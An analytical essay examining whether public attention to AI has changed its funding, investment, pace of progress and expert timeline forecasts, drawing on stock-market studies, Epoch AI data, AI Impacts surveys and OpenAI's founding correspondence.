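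The market for expert systems fell in the late 1980s. Their large collections of rules had proved expensive to maintain, and ordinary computers had caught up with the specialised machines that companies had bought to run them. The Japanese project ended in the 1990s without achieving its most ambitious aims. But this winter didn't affect all of AI. Research on neural networks was reviving in the same years, and Hutchins records in *Machine Translation* that the 1980s also brought a revival of translation research and the first operational systems of a new generation.

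### AlphaGo and China's national plan

AlphaGo, a program from Google's AI company DeepMind, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go in March 2016 and the Chinese champion Ke Jie in May 2017. That July, China's State Council published a national plan to make the country the world's leading centre of AI innovation by 2030. Many commentators have called the matches China's "Sputnik moment". Others reused the phrase in 2025, when a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek alarmed American investors.

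The original Sputnik is a useful standard for this claim. The Soviet Union launched the satellite in October 1957, and the United States created ARPA in response the following year. Sputnik also sped up the growth of American science funding to its fastest rate, but Olazaran points out that this growth had begun soon after the Second World War.

China had also made AI a priority before the match against Lee. State Council guidelines on "Internet Plus", the use of the internet across the economy, named it as one in July 2015, eight months before the match. Government bodies issued a three-year AI plan in May 2016, so soon after the match that officials had probably been working on it beforehand. The national plan appeared less than two months after Ke's defeat, too short a time to draft such a document from scratch.

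The matches could still have made the plan more ambitious. The 2017 document set much larger goals than its predecessors, and officials who had watched AlphaGo win may have found those goals easier to defend. But the advances in neural networks that made AlphaGo possible were also improving speech and image recognition, which gave China a reason to invest even without the matches. The United States had also published an AI research strategy in October 2016. The timing therefore rules out AlphaGo as the origin of China's AI policy, but doesn't show how much the matches influenced it.

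### Did publicity or poor results do the damage?

In the three early slumps, funders had started to demand practical returns. The Mansfield Amendment made this a rule for the Pentagon, and Lighthill had held this view all his life. ALPAC considered two grounds for funding machine translation, intellectual interest relevant to an agency's mission and clear practical benefit, and decided that only the second applied. A field that had earlier received money for interesting ideas would have struggled under such tests even without newspaper coverage.

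Whether results count as poor depends on the comparison. ALPAC mainly compared machine translation with human translators. For category A, Lighthill compared AI with ordinary engineering, which had already produced an automatic landing system that outperformed human pilots. The system's certified failure rate was below one in ten million. AI's pattern recognition couldn't yet compete with conventional methods. In both cases the technology fell short of a working alternative, and more modest publicity wouldn't have changed that.

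Robots were different because there was no working alternative to compare them with. Lighthill conceded that it might be fairer to judge robot research by its achievements than by early expectations, but he defended using expectations by arguing that some people were still making "wild predictions". Publicity did contribute to his verdict on robots, the category where his criticism was harshest and the later cuts were concentrated.

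Poor results therefore seem to have caused most of the damage, while publicity made it worse by raising the standard that results were judged against and antagonising rivals. The evidence that publicity increased spending is strongest for the Fifth Generation project, where the claims came from a foreign competitor. Governments that feared falling behind had a reason to act before anyone knew whether the claims were true, whereas a funder assessing its own researchers could wait for results.

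These cases are famous partly because they were dramatic, which limits what we can conclude from them. Historians have less reason to write about a field that made exaggerated claims and kept its funding, or one that lost its funding without being in the news. Shakey fits neither description, because its builders gained from the 1970 Life article, if Olazaran is right, and then lost funding within a few years when American funders also cut robotics.

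## Does attention bring money into AI, and does the money speed it up?

Governments paid for most AI research during the early waves of publicity. Since 2022, most of the money has come from technology companies and private investors. For publicity to improve models through this funding, it has to affect investment decisions, and the money then has to pay for chips and data centres. These steps take anywhere from days, for a share price to move, to years, for some data centres to be built.

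### Share prices after ChatGPT

The best evidence on whether attention brings money into AI comes from the stock market. In *Generative AI and Firm Values*, Eisfeldt, Schubert and colleagues (2024) studied whether ChatGPT's launch raised the value of companies whose employees do work that it could help with or take over. They had a language model judge whether ChatGPT could make people more effective at each of the 19,265 tasks that make up 923 occupations. They then used online career profiles to work out the mix of occupations at each listed American company.

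The researchers sorted the companies into five groups by exposure and followed their shares from 30 November to 14 December 2022. They chose these two weeks because of the attention ChatGPT was getting on Twitter, where daily mentions passed 100,000 within days of the launch and were still around 50,000 two weeks later. After adjusting for market-wide movements, shares in the most exposed group gained 0.44 percentage points a day more than shares in the least exposed group, which added up to almost 5 percent. There was no significant gap just before the launch, and the gain didn't reverse over the next three months. Leaving out technology companies made little difference.

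This study comes closer than most to separating the effect of attention from that of capability. OpenAI released GPT-3.5, the family of models behind ChatGPT, in March 2022, according to the table of models in *AI capabilities progress has sped up* by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI. Investors could have revalued these companies months before ChatGPT, but Eisfeldt and colleagues found no sign of that in the three months before the launch. However, ChatGPT made the model much easier to use, which gave investors a real reason to expect higher profits, and the researchers treat the launch as a technological shock.

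The test couldn't be repeated for GPT-4, released in March 2023, because investors already knew it was coming. Shares in the exposed companies rose again in the weeks before the release.

The study is weaker evidence about funding for AI development. Most of the exposed companies were potential users of AI, and a higher share price gives a company no cash until it sells new shares. The gains may have mattered more for suppliers. Nvidia, whose chips developers use to train AI models, more than doubled in value between the start of 2023 and 19 September that year. But Nvidia was selling many more chips, so its shares would probably have risen even with much less publicity.

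*The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) links share prices to AI use, which it measures with data from OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to many companies' models. How closely a company's share price followed growth in AI use helped predict its later returns. Investors therefore seem to respond to how much people use AI as well as how much they hear about it.

### Companies that only talk about AI

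Executives began to talk about AI much more after ChatGPT. *AI Hype or Reality?* (Kalyani, Ozkan and colleagues, 2025) reports that the number of sentences mentioning AI on earnings calls, where managers present quarterly results to investors, rose more than fivefold. In China, the number of listed companies that mentioned AI in their earnings communications grew by more than 380 percent between the third quarter of 2022 and the second quarter of 2025, according to *Detecting Corporate AI-Washing via Cross-Modal Semantic Inconsistency Learning* (2026).

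"AI washing" means exaggerating or inventing investment in AI. To find out how common it is, *AI Washing* (Li, 2025) compares what 721 American companies said about their AI projects between 2016 and mid-2024 with the share of their jobs that involved AI, based on employees' résumés. The study leaves out the information and technology industries and counts only claims about current, in-house projects in managers' prepared remarks.

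Companies that talked more about AI didn't go on to employ more AI staff, even two years later. Their shares still tended to rise around the earnings announcement. Over the following 180 trading days, investors marked down companies that had talked about AI without hiring AI staff. Companies that did employ more AI staff filed more AI patents later, which suggests that counts of AI staff based on résumés capture real investment.

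*Talk, Walk, and Market Response* (2026) finds a similar pattern among Chinese companies outside finance. Short-term investors bought in response to companies' talk about AI, while long-term institutional investors tended to sell. In both countries, some of the money that followed the publicity went to companies contributing little to AI.

A simple count of companies that mention AI can overstate how many are investing in it, because some mention it only as a risk. *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025) finds that the share of American companies mentioning AI in the business section of their annual reports rose from 12 percent in 2020 to nearly 25 percent in 2024. But 43 percent mentioned it as a risk in 2024, a sevenfold increase in two years, and 26 percent mentioned it only as a risk.

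### Funding for the developers

Venture funding is more direct evidence of whether money reached developers. According to Stanford University's AI Index for 2024, private investment in generative AI (systems that produce text, images and other content) reached $25.2 billion in 2023, nearly eight times as much as in 2022, while private investment in AI as a whole fell. We would expect this if ChatGPT's publicity drew investors to generative AI, but the technology was also improving quickly, which gave them another reason to prefer it.

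One deal may account for much of the increase. In January 2023, Microsoft announced a new investment in OpenAI, which the press put at $10 billion. But Microsoft had first invested in OpenAI in 2019, and newspapers reported advanced talks about more funding in October 2022, the month before ChatGPT's launch. Publicity about ChatGPT therefore can't have started the talks, though it may have increased the sum or sped up the deal.

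Google reacted to ChatGPT within weeks. In December 2022, the New York Times reported that managers had declared a "code red" and that chief executive Sundar Pichai had moved teams onto AI products. Google announced its chatbot Bard on 6 February 2023, and Microsoft presented its new Bing the next day. Google's parent company, Alphabet, lost about $100 billion in market value in a day when people noticed a factual error in a Bard advertisement. In April, Google merged its two main AI research groups, Google Brain and DeepMind.

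Google had built chatbots before ChatGPT came out but hadn't released them widely. ChatGPT made waiting look more dangerous. Press coverage was only part of the reason, because a rival product with over a million users would have worried Google even if no newspaper had written about it.

This episode is good evidence that a competitor's sudden fame can hurry a developer into releasing products, but weaker evidence that research sped up. Engineers who spend the spring fixing a search chatbot have less time to develop new methods, although a successful product can bring in money for later research.

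### DeepSeek and the delayed market reaction

Investors reacted to the Chinese company DeepSeek about a month after it published some of its most surprising results. On 26 December 2024, DeepSeek released its V3 model with a technical report on how little computing it had needed. Epoch AI estimates that training V3 took about a sixth as much computation as training GPT-4. On 20 January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a model built on V3 that works through a problem at length before answering.

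On 27 January, Nvidia's shares fell by 17 percent, after DeepSeek's app had topped Apple's American download chart over the weekend and become a major news story. Investors apparently feared that developers would need far fewer chips than expected. Nvidia lost about $590 billion in market value, the largest one-day loss any company had suffered on the American stock market.

The market reacted only once the story was widely covered. By then, V3's training figures had been public for 32 days and R1 for seven, four of them US trading days. R1 did add important information, since it scored well above V3 and fairly close to OpenAI's best model of the time. But the timing fits a reaction to media attention better than a reaction to new technical information, although some of the delay may have been investors working out what the results meant.

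The fall in share prices didn't reduce spending on data centres. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together made capital investments of more than $400 billion in 2025, up from about $250 billion the year before, according to Mint's *Big Tech's spending spree is about far more than capex* (2026). Attention can therefore change a company's market value by hundreds of billions of dollars without changing how much the big buyers of chips spend.

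### From money to data centres

Capital spending by these four companies surged only in 2024, about a year after the publicity around ChatGPT. Their accounts show a total of about $150 billion in both 2022 and 2023. AI spending may have grown somewhat in 2023 even though the total was flat, because Amazon was building fewer warehouses that year.

The four companies spent over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84 percent more than a year earlier, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). They plan to spend $720–740 billion in all of 2026, up from the roughly $640 billion they planned in January. Microsoft recently cut its plan by $5 billion because suppliers delivered capacity late, so having the money doesn't guarantee getting computing power on time.

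| Step | Delay | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Publicity to share prices | Days to weeks | Exposed companies after ChatGPT |
| Publicity to product decisions | Weeks to months | Google's announcement of Bard |
| Publicity to a surge in capital spending | About a year | Flat total in 2023, sharp rise in 2024 |
| Building a data centre | Four months to several years | xAI's Colossus took 122 days, in an existing factory |
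| Training a model | About two months or more | DeepSeek-V3 took 55 days |
| Testing before release | Up to seven months | GPT-4, from August 2022 to March 2023 |

Developers can turn funding into better models sooner by renting existing computing power. A developer that raised money in early 2023 could have rented chips and released a better model within a year or so. Training a model in a newly built data centre would usually have taken longer, and local opposition to data centres can add to the delay.

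Much of the spending also goes to serving customers, which produces revenue but doesn't directly improve the next model. In 2025, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had spent about $7 billion on computing in 2024, of which roughly $5 billion went to research and training. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft sell cloud services and advertising on a much larger scale, so research probably makes up a smaller share of their spending.

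Until recently, these companies could pay for their data centres without outside funding. In the first nine months of 2025, their operations brought in $401.7 billion in cash, and they spent $257.4 billion on capital investment. A year later the figures were $498 billion and $496.7 billion, according to the Turkish report *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım*. Companies that have to borrow depend more on investors' confidence than companies that pay from their own revenue, which can ignore a bad week on the stock market. That may be why DeepSeek's success had so little effect on spending.

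Investors' confidence weakened in October 2026, when the largest technology companies lost nearly $900 billion in market value after their third-quarter results, according to Financial Times figures cited in Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*. Alphabet, Amazon and Meta together spent $45.2 billion more than their operations brought in that quarter. But revenue at Amazon's cloud business grew by 39 percent, so customers were paying for computing power.

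A bust is possible if that revenue grows too slowly to cover the spending. The market for expert systems had a much smaller bust in the late 1980s. A bust in AI would probably slow its development by delaying new data centres, though developers could keep using the existing ones, perhaps at lower prices.

### Did the money cause the acceleration of 2024?

Epoch AI combines many test results into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The best score rose by about 8 points a year before 8 April 2024 and by about 15 points a year afterwards. The change came 16 months after ChatGPT's launch, so money raised in early 2023 had time to contribute to it.

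The date is uncertain. The estimate depends on only 17 record-setting models, and Epoch AI's 90 percent interval for the change runs from March 2023 to August 2024. The speed-up could have been anywhere from 1.3-fold to 3.1-fold. Epoch AI didn't compare a sudden change with smooth exponential growth, so progress may have sped up gradually.

If extra money had caused the acceleration by paying for larger training runs, the better models should have used much more computation than GPT-4. The table uses Epoch AI's estimates of training computation, most of which are rough.

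| Model | Release | Training computation (GPT-4 = 1) | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 1 | 125.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 1.3 | 130.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 0.2 | 139.3 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 24 | 147.4 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 | 150.0 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet set a new record with only slightly more computation than GPT-4. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which made the model, wrote that it cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. R1 scored far higher than GPT-4 with about a fifth of the computation, and GPT-5 beat Grok 4 with about an eighth. In these comparisons, better methods evidently mattered more than the size of the final training run.

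The growth in computation had also begun long before ChatGPT. Epoch AI's estimates imply that the computation used to train the largest models grew by a factor of about 4.5 a year from GPT-3 in May 2020 to GPT-4 in March 2023. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, before publicity about ChatGPT could have brought in money for it. From GPT-4 to Grok 4, the factor was about 3.9 a year. Two pairs of models are too few to give a precise trend, but they show no sign that the largest training runs grew faster after 2022.

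But keeping up that rate became much more expensive. A company that multiplies its computation by four every year soon needs billions of dollars, even if chips get cheaper. ChatGPT's success may therefore have prevented a slowdown caused by a lack of money. This effect is easy to miss because a chart of past progress can't show a slowdown that never happened.

Reasoning models are a stronger explanation for the acceleration. Developers train them through reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers, and let them work through a problem at length before responding. OpenAI released the first ones, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested eight possible trends on four measures of capability. Progress clearly accelerated on three of them, and separate trend lines for reasoning models and other models fitted those three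 best overall. Reasoning models improved two to three times as fast as the others. Using data up to September 2026, Epoch AI estimates that reasoning models improve by 14 points a year and other models by 6.

The acceleration appeared in measures that rely heavily on mathematics and programming, where a computer can easily check answers and reward the correct ones. The fourth measure, based on unusual programming tasks that allow a model only five attempts, showed no acceleration, although it had little data from before the reasoning models. This pattern suggests that the acceleration came from a change in training methods, since there is no reason why extra money alone would favour subjects with easily checked answers.

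Epoch AI's first estimate puts the change five months before the first reasoning model, which may be because the estimate required the slow and fast trends to meet at a single point. If scores actually jumped in September, the fitted fast trend would have to start earlier to reach the new level.

Reasoning probably isn't the whole explanation, though. Among models Epoch AI classifies as non-reasoning, the best score rose by only 1.4 points in the 13 months to April 2024, then by another 10 points in less than 11 months. GPT-4's score is uncertain by several points, so the slow first year may partly reflect measurement error. Some later non-reasoning models may also have benefited from techniques or data developed for reasoning models. If these factors don't account for the faster rise, something other than reasoning also sped up progress in 2024.

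Money raised in 2023 could be part of that something else. Amazon agreed in September 2023 to invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic, which released the record-setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet nine months later. The money could have helped by paying for researchers, data and experiments, even without a gigantic training run. Epoch AI's estimate suggests that most of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments and unreleased models, which the table above leaves out.

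The money may have helped reasoning models in the same way. Part of the idea was older than ChatGPT, since OpenAI researchers had published work in 2021 on training models to check solutions to maths problems. Turning it into a product took years of further experiments, which ChatGPT's success helped to fund. Reasoning models and extra money are not fully separate explanations.

By late 2026, AI itself had become another possible cause of faster progress. According to Globaia, METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimated in November 2026 that progress at Anthropic had about doubled. If AI tools caused much of that increase, more recent data will be even less useful for isolating the effect of money.

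Nobody has measured how much less investors would have spent if ChatGPT had launched quietly, or how much later reasoning models would then have appeared. Only a few companies build frontier models, and they all compete for the same investors, researchers and chips. ChatGPT's fame affected all of them at once, so there is no unaffected company to compare them with.

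## Does attention change expert forecasts?

Expert timelines also became shorter after ChatGPT was released. Researchers may have revised them because the models had improved, or because people around them were talking about AI more.

The longest series of comparable forecasts comes from AI Impacts, a research organisation in Berkeley, California, that has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. The forecasts changed most between the surveys of summer 2022 (*2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, 2022) and October 2023. ChatGPT and GPT-4 both came out between those surveys, so the change could reflect either media attention or progress in AI itself.

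### The AI Impacts surveys

The main question in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) is when "high-level machine intelligence" will be feasible, meaning machines that can do every task, unaided, better and more cheaply than human workers. Half of the respondents named the years by which they saw a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of reaching it. The other half estimated the chance of reaching it within 10, 20 and 40 years. The researchers fitted a curve to each person's three answers, averaged the curves, and reported the year in which the average reached 50 percent. Opinions varied widely, so that year isn't necessarily close to most respondents' own forecasts.

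AI Impacts ran its most recent survey in December 2024 but didn't publish it until September 2026, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). The table's 2016 figures come from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017).

| Survey | Respondents | 50% chance for all tasks | 50% chance for all occupations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | about 2138 |
| Summer 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
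| October 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

The forecast date for tasks moved by only one year between 2016 and 2022, although AI improved a great deal, and then moved by 13 years in 14 months. The small change before 2022 doesn't necessarily mean that researchers ignored the progress, because a forecast should stay the same when progress is about as fast as the forecaster expected.

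A change in who received the survey probably doesn't explain this. AI Impacts invited authors from two leading machine-learning conferences in 2016 and 2022, and authors from six conferences and journals in 2023. But in 2023, authors from the original two conferences gave answers very similar to those of the full sample.

### How much the wording matters

The last column of the table comes from a question about when machines will be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. Yet the forecast dates for all tasks and all occupations were 69 years apart in 2023 and 56 years apart in 2024. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *AI Impacts Survey* that the 2023 answers together imply that machines will outperform people at everything, including AI research, for generations before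 every job can be automated.

Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the gap, but the questions differ in more than one word. Only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before the question about all occupations, respondents estimated when AI could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and named a job they thought would be among the last to go. Thinking about particular jobs may have reminded them of obstacles to automation.

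A smaller change in wording also had a large effect. In 2023, respondents who named years for fixed probabilities put a 50 percent chance of high-level machine intelligence 17 years away, while those who gave probabilities for fixed years put it 34 years away. AI Impacts used the same mix of wordings in each survey, so wording can't explain why the dates moved between surveys. But people whose answers depend this much on wording probably don't have a firm date in mind, so a change of mood can influence them more easily.

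### Why did the dates move in 2023?

Some of the technology behind ChatGPT was already available before the 2022 survey. Researchers who worked on other kinds of AI may not have looked at it closely until ChatGPT made it famous. If so, attention shortened their timelines by leading them to evidence they had missed. GPT-4 was then new evidence for everyone.

The 2022 and 2023 surveys shared 32 questions about narrower tasks, such as folding laundry. On average, the expected dates for these tasks moved only one year earlier, and 11 of the 32 moved later. If researchers had concluded that AI was progressing much faster, we would expect these dates to move much earlier too, so the 13-year change looks more like a shift in general mood. However, researchers expected most of these tasks within about ten years, so the dates had less room to move earlier.

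The year by which the researchers saw a 10 percent chance of high-level machine intelligence moved only from 2029 to 2027, so they hadn't decided that it was about to arrive, either.

Researchers' estimates of AI's dangers are harder to attribute to news coverage, because they did not rise in 2023. Articles about AI's dangers became much more common that year, and two open letters about AI safety attracted many signatures and wide publicity. Yet the average probability that researchers gave to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, fell from 14 to 9 percent. On a separate question about AI causing extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power, the median stayed at 5 percent in 2023 and rose to 10 percent in December 2024.

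### Forecasts that didn't simply shorten

In August 2025, the median forecast on Metaculus, a public forecasting website, was that "weakly general AI" would arrive in April 2027. By July 2026, the median had moved to August 2028, so the expected wait had grown from 20 months to 25. The question requires a single system to pass several set tests, including a conversation test and a video game from the 1980s. Some of the delay may reflect doubts about when anyone will run these tests, rather than about AI. A forecast also tends to move later when its earliest possible dates pass without the event.

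The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a panel of AI experts and "superforecasters", people with a strong record of accurate predictions. Its definition of AGI requires a commercially available system that outperforms 90 percent of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of their useful non-physical tasks. The system may cost no more than five times as much as human labour. In spring 2026, the median expert expected AGI by 2050 and the median superforecaster by 2047, according to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

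Those dates are conditional on most of the panel agreeing before 2100 that AGI exists, which the median expert thought 80 percent likely. Without that condition, the experts' 50 percent date would probably fall between 2050 and 2065.

AI Impacts uses an even stricter definition than this one, because it includes physical work and requires machines to be cheaper than people. Yet the Institute's experts gave a later date, even though they answered more than a year after AI Impacts' most recent respondents. The Institute's panel also includes economists and policy researchers, so the choice of experts may affect a forecast more than an extra year of publicity does.

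These results contradict the simple claim that timelines shorten whenever AI gets more attention. They don't show that attention had no effect in 2023, because Metaculus forecasters might have moved their date even later if AI had been out of the news.

The Institute provides a better test of whether opinions follow the news, because it surveyed some of the same people in both summer 2025 and spring 2026. Each time, they rated how important AI would be by 2040 on a scale that goes up to 10. The average rose by 0.20 among experts and 0.39 among superforecasters, but by only 0.07 among the public. Most of the public have little information about AI beyond news coverage and their own use of it, so we would expect a larger change among them if coverage were the main influence. However, experts and superforecasters may simply read more AI news.

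Excitement didn't make the experts' short-term forecasts too bold. The Institute asked how long a software task AI could complete with 80 percent reliability by the end of 2026, measured by the time a human expert would need. The median expert said 3.4 hours, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. Before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

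### Do forecasters always say 20 years?

The best-known study of older forecasts is *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012). It used a database of 257 predictions about AI made since the 1950s, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. The most common prediction was that human-level AI was 15 to 25 years away. The study found no support for the popular theory that people predict AI will arrive just before their own deaths.

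In the AI Impacts surveys, the expected wait fell from 45 years in 2016 to 18 years in 2024. Eight years of that drop came from the time that passed between the surveys, and the other 19 came from an earlier forecast date. This doesn't fit the pattern of a wait that hardly changes from one decade to the next, which would mean that neither evidence nor attention had much effect on it.

Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts' predictions looked just like everyone else's. Grace (2016) showed in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* that this result came from a spreadsheet mistake, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed. The column they had used to identify experts recorded how each prediction had been justified, so the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the roboticist Rodney Brooks appeared among both the experts and the non-experts.

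In Armstrong's recount, 54 percent of predictions by researchers who specialised in AGI put human-level AI 10 to 25 years away, compared with 27 percent of those by other AI researchers and 13 percent of those by people who were neither researchers nor futurists. Armstrong warned that the data were very sparse.

A database of published predictions also leaves out people who never published one. In 1972 the AI researcher Donald Michie polled people attending a lecture series in London, and most thought human-level AI was at least 50 years away, according to *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019). Two years earlier, Life magazine had attributed to Minsky a forecast that human-level AI would arrive in three to eight years. Bold predictions are more likely to make the news, so attention can make experts as a group seem to expect AI sooner even if none of them has changed their mind.

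### How attention could mislead or help forecasters

Attention could change who answers a survey. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports a poll that 170 people answered in 2012 and 2013, 72 of whom had attended a conference on AGI. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (Walsh, 2017) points out that only 29 were among the most cited AI authors. The median respondent saw a 50 percent chance that by 2040 AI could do most human professions as well as a typical person. That is close to AI Impacts' latest date, although AI got little press coverage in 2012. Experts evidently gave early dates without a wave of publicity, at least when many of them had chosen to work on AGI.

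AI Impacts tries to avoid this problem by emailing every author it can reach, offering payment and describing the subject only as "the future of AI progress". In 2023, only about 10 percent of respondents said they were particularly interested in the effects of smarter-than-human machines, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. Respondents who had thought little about the subject gave the same median risk of extinction as the full sample, but that comparison covers only estimates of danger, not dates.

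Other kinds of selection remain. The response rate fell from 21 percent in 2016 to 15 percent in 2023 and 10 percent in 2024. Respondents who had gone to university in Asia expected high-level machine intelligence 11 years earlier than the rest, but were less likely to take part. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented too, because those companies now publish less. This may have made the 2042 date later. In *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers and found that academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at these companies.

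Attention could also change who works in the field. The median respondent in 2023 had spent five years in their area of AI, so about half had entered it after the 2016 survey. Some newcomers may have chosen AI because publicity convinced them it would soon be important. Their arrival could affect comparisons with 2016, but the 2022 and 2023 surveys were only 14 months apart, which is too short for it to explain much of the change in forecasts between them.

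Forecasters may also herd, copying one another to avoid looking foolish. Herding should bring their answers closer together, but researchers still gave a wide range of dates in 2023. Some studies try to prevent herding with the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasoning and then revise their answers. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* (2026) describes a three-round study in which 272 experts still disagreed, with no single risk among the top three concerns of more than 27 percent of them.

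Vivid demonstrations could have a stronger effect on people outside the field. Walsh polled readers of an article about Libratus, an AI that had beaten professional poker players. Their median forecast for high-level machine intelligence was 2039, much earlier than the dates experts gave. But he didn't poll a comparison group who hadn't read the article, and people who choose to read about AI may already expect it sooner. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey, the public instead expected slower progress than experts. The median member of the public expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks reliably by 2037, while the median expert said 2030.

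Polls taken during a wave of alarm are hard to interpret without an earlier poll to compare them with. In early October 2026, 22 percent of 103 researchers told the publication Cybernews that AGI already existed, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026). Cybernews defined AGI as AI that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, a much easier standard to meet than the Forecasting Research Institute's. The definition alone could account for the high figure.

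Attention can also improve forecasts. It attracts funding for larger surveys and brings in people willing to check them. Grace found the spreadsheet error because Armstrong and Sotala had published their data and she was reusing it. The Forecasting Research Institute asks many questions with answers that anyone can check within a few years, and those answers will show whose forecasts deserve attention.

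Adding forecasters helps most when they make different mistakes, because those tend to cancel out in the average. If thousands of people have all drawn the same wrong conclusion from the same news, averaging their answers won't correct it.

### When a forecast becomes news

AI Impacts' first survey was the 16th most discussed research paper in the world in 2017. When the 2023 results came out in January 2024, VentureBeat reported a 50 percent chance that AI would beat humans at all tasks within about 20 years. A headline about the same survey's 50 percent chance of automating all jobs by 2116 would have been much less exciting.

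The same results became news again in October 2025, when a journal published the paper and PYMNTS's *AI Experts Predict Human-Level Intelligence Could Arrive by 2047* described the survey as released that month. ViveUSA's *¿Cuándo la IA superará a los humanos?* was still reporting the 2047 date in November 2026, two months after AI Impacts published a newer one. A burst of articles about timelines may therefore contain no new evidence. The press also turns to forecasts when AI is already in the news. During the alarm of September 2026, a Bloomberg article that Insider.gr published in Greek drew on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel to discuss whether AI would kill everyone. Results of the December 2024 survey came out in the same month, but its respondents had answered 21 months earlier, so they can't have been reacting to the alarm.

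A short timeline can also be a reason to invest. Chips become outdated within years, so an investor has much more reason to build a data centre for human-level AI now if they expect it in 2029 than if they expect it in 2047. Scenarios such as *AI 2027*, whose dates have since been revised, may also encourage investors to hurry, and a developer who thinks a rival is close to human-level AI may race to build it first.

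Companies that need money benefit when investors believe in short timelines. Portfolio reports that the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expects much less progress than the heads of the leading AI companies do. Those executives have a financial interest in sounding confident, but they also see models that outsiders don't, so the difference doesn't prove that they are exaggerating.

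Nobody seems to have measured how much investment a published forecast attracts. If the effect is large, a forecast of short timelines could be partly self-fulfilling, because the investment would speed up research. Respondents to the 2023 survey thought AI would have progressed substantially more slowly if the field had received half as much funding over the previous decade. But their estimates varied widely, and so many chose exactly 0 or 100 percent that Grace and colleagues suspected some had misunderstood the question.

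## Does public alarm speed AI up or slow it down?

A warning that AI will soon surpass people can attract the same investors as a promise that it will. *Information Hazards*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011), describes an "attention hazard", where drawing attention to a powerful idea makes harm more likely even though the idea was already public. Bostrom reasons that someone who wants to do harm has countless methods to choose from and doesn't know which would work best. If a government talks constantly about defending itself against viruses, an attacker may conclude that viruses are worth looking into.

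Suppressing an idea can also backfire, because secrecy suggests that the idea is valuable. Bostrom admitted that studying threats to humanity's survival might do more harm than good, though he hoped it would usually reduce the danger.

People who respond to a warning about AI may mean well. If a book argues that the first superintelligence could take control of the world, a reader might decide that nobody should build one, or he might decide to build one himself before someone less careful does.

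### Did warnings help to found OpenAI?

Bostrom's 2014 book about the dangers of advanced AI, *Superintelligence*, became a New York Times best-seller, according to The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015). Elon Musk recommended it on Twitter in August 2014 and wrote that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. In *Machine intelligence, part 1* (2015), Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, called the book the best thing he had seen on the subject. He also wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence.

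On 25 May 2015, Altman emailed Musk that he had been wondering whether humanity could be stopped from developing AI, and had concluded "almost definitely not". Since it would happen anyway, he thought someone other than Google should do it first, and he suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI". The exchange, later made public, appears in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. The two men announced OpenAI that December as a non-profit laboratory.

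Their emails show that they particularly feared Google's DeepMind. In February 2016 Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that it would be really bad news if DeepMind won. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, later wrote that he shared Musk's concern that DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, could create an "AGI dictatorship", according to the court exhibits listed by Tech Emails. Altman also put building AI ahead of regulating it, proposing in June 2015 to delay a letter about regulation until the laboratory was under way.

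OpenAI had promised to share its technology widely. Six days after its launch, Slate Star Codex's *Should AI Be Open?* (2015) argued that this could backfire. An acquaintance sent Musk the article. In Sutskever's summary, the danger was that open research would help an unscrupulous person with enough computers build an unsafe AI. He replied that OpenAI should share less as it got closer to its goal, but that sharing everything was right for now because it helped with recruitment.

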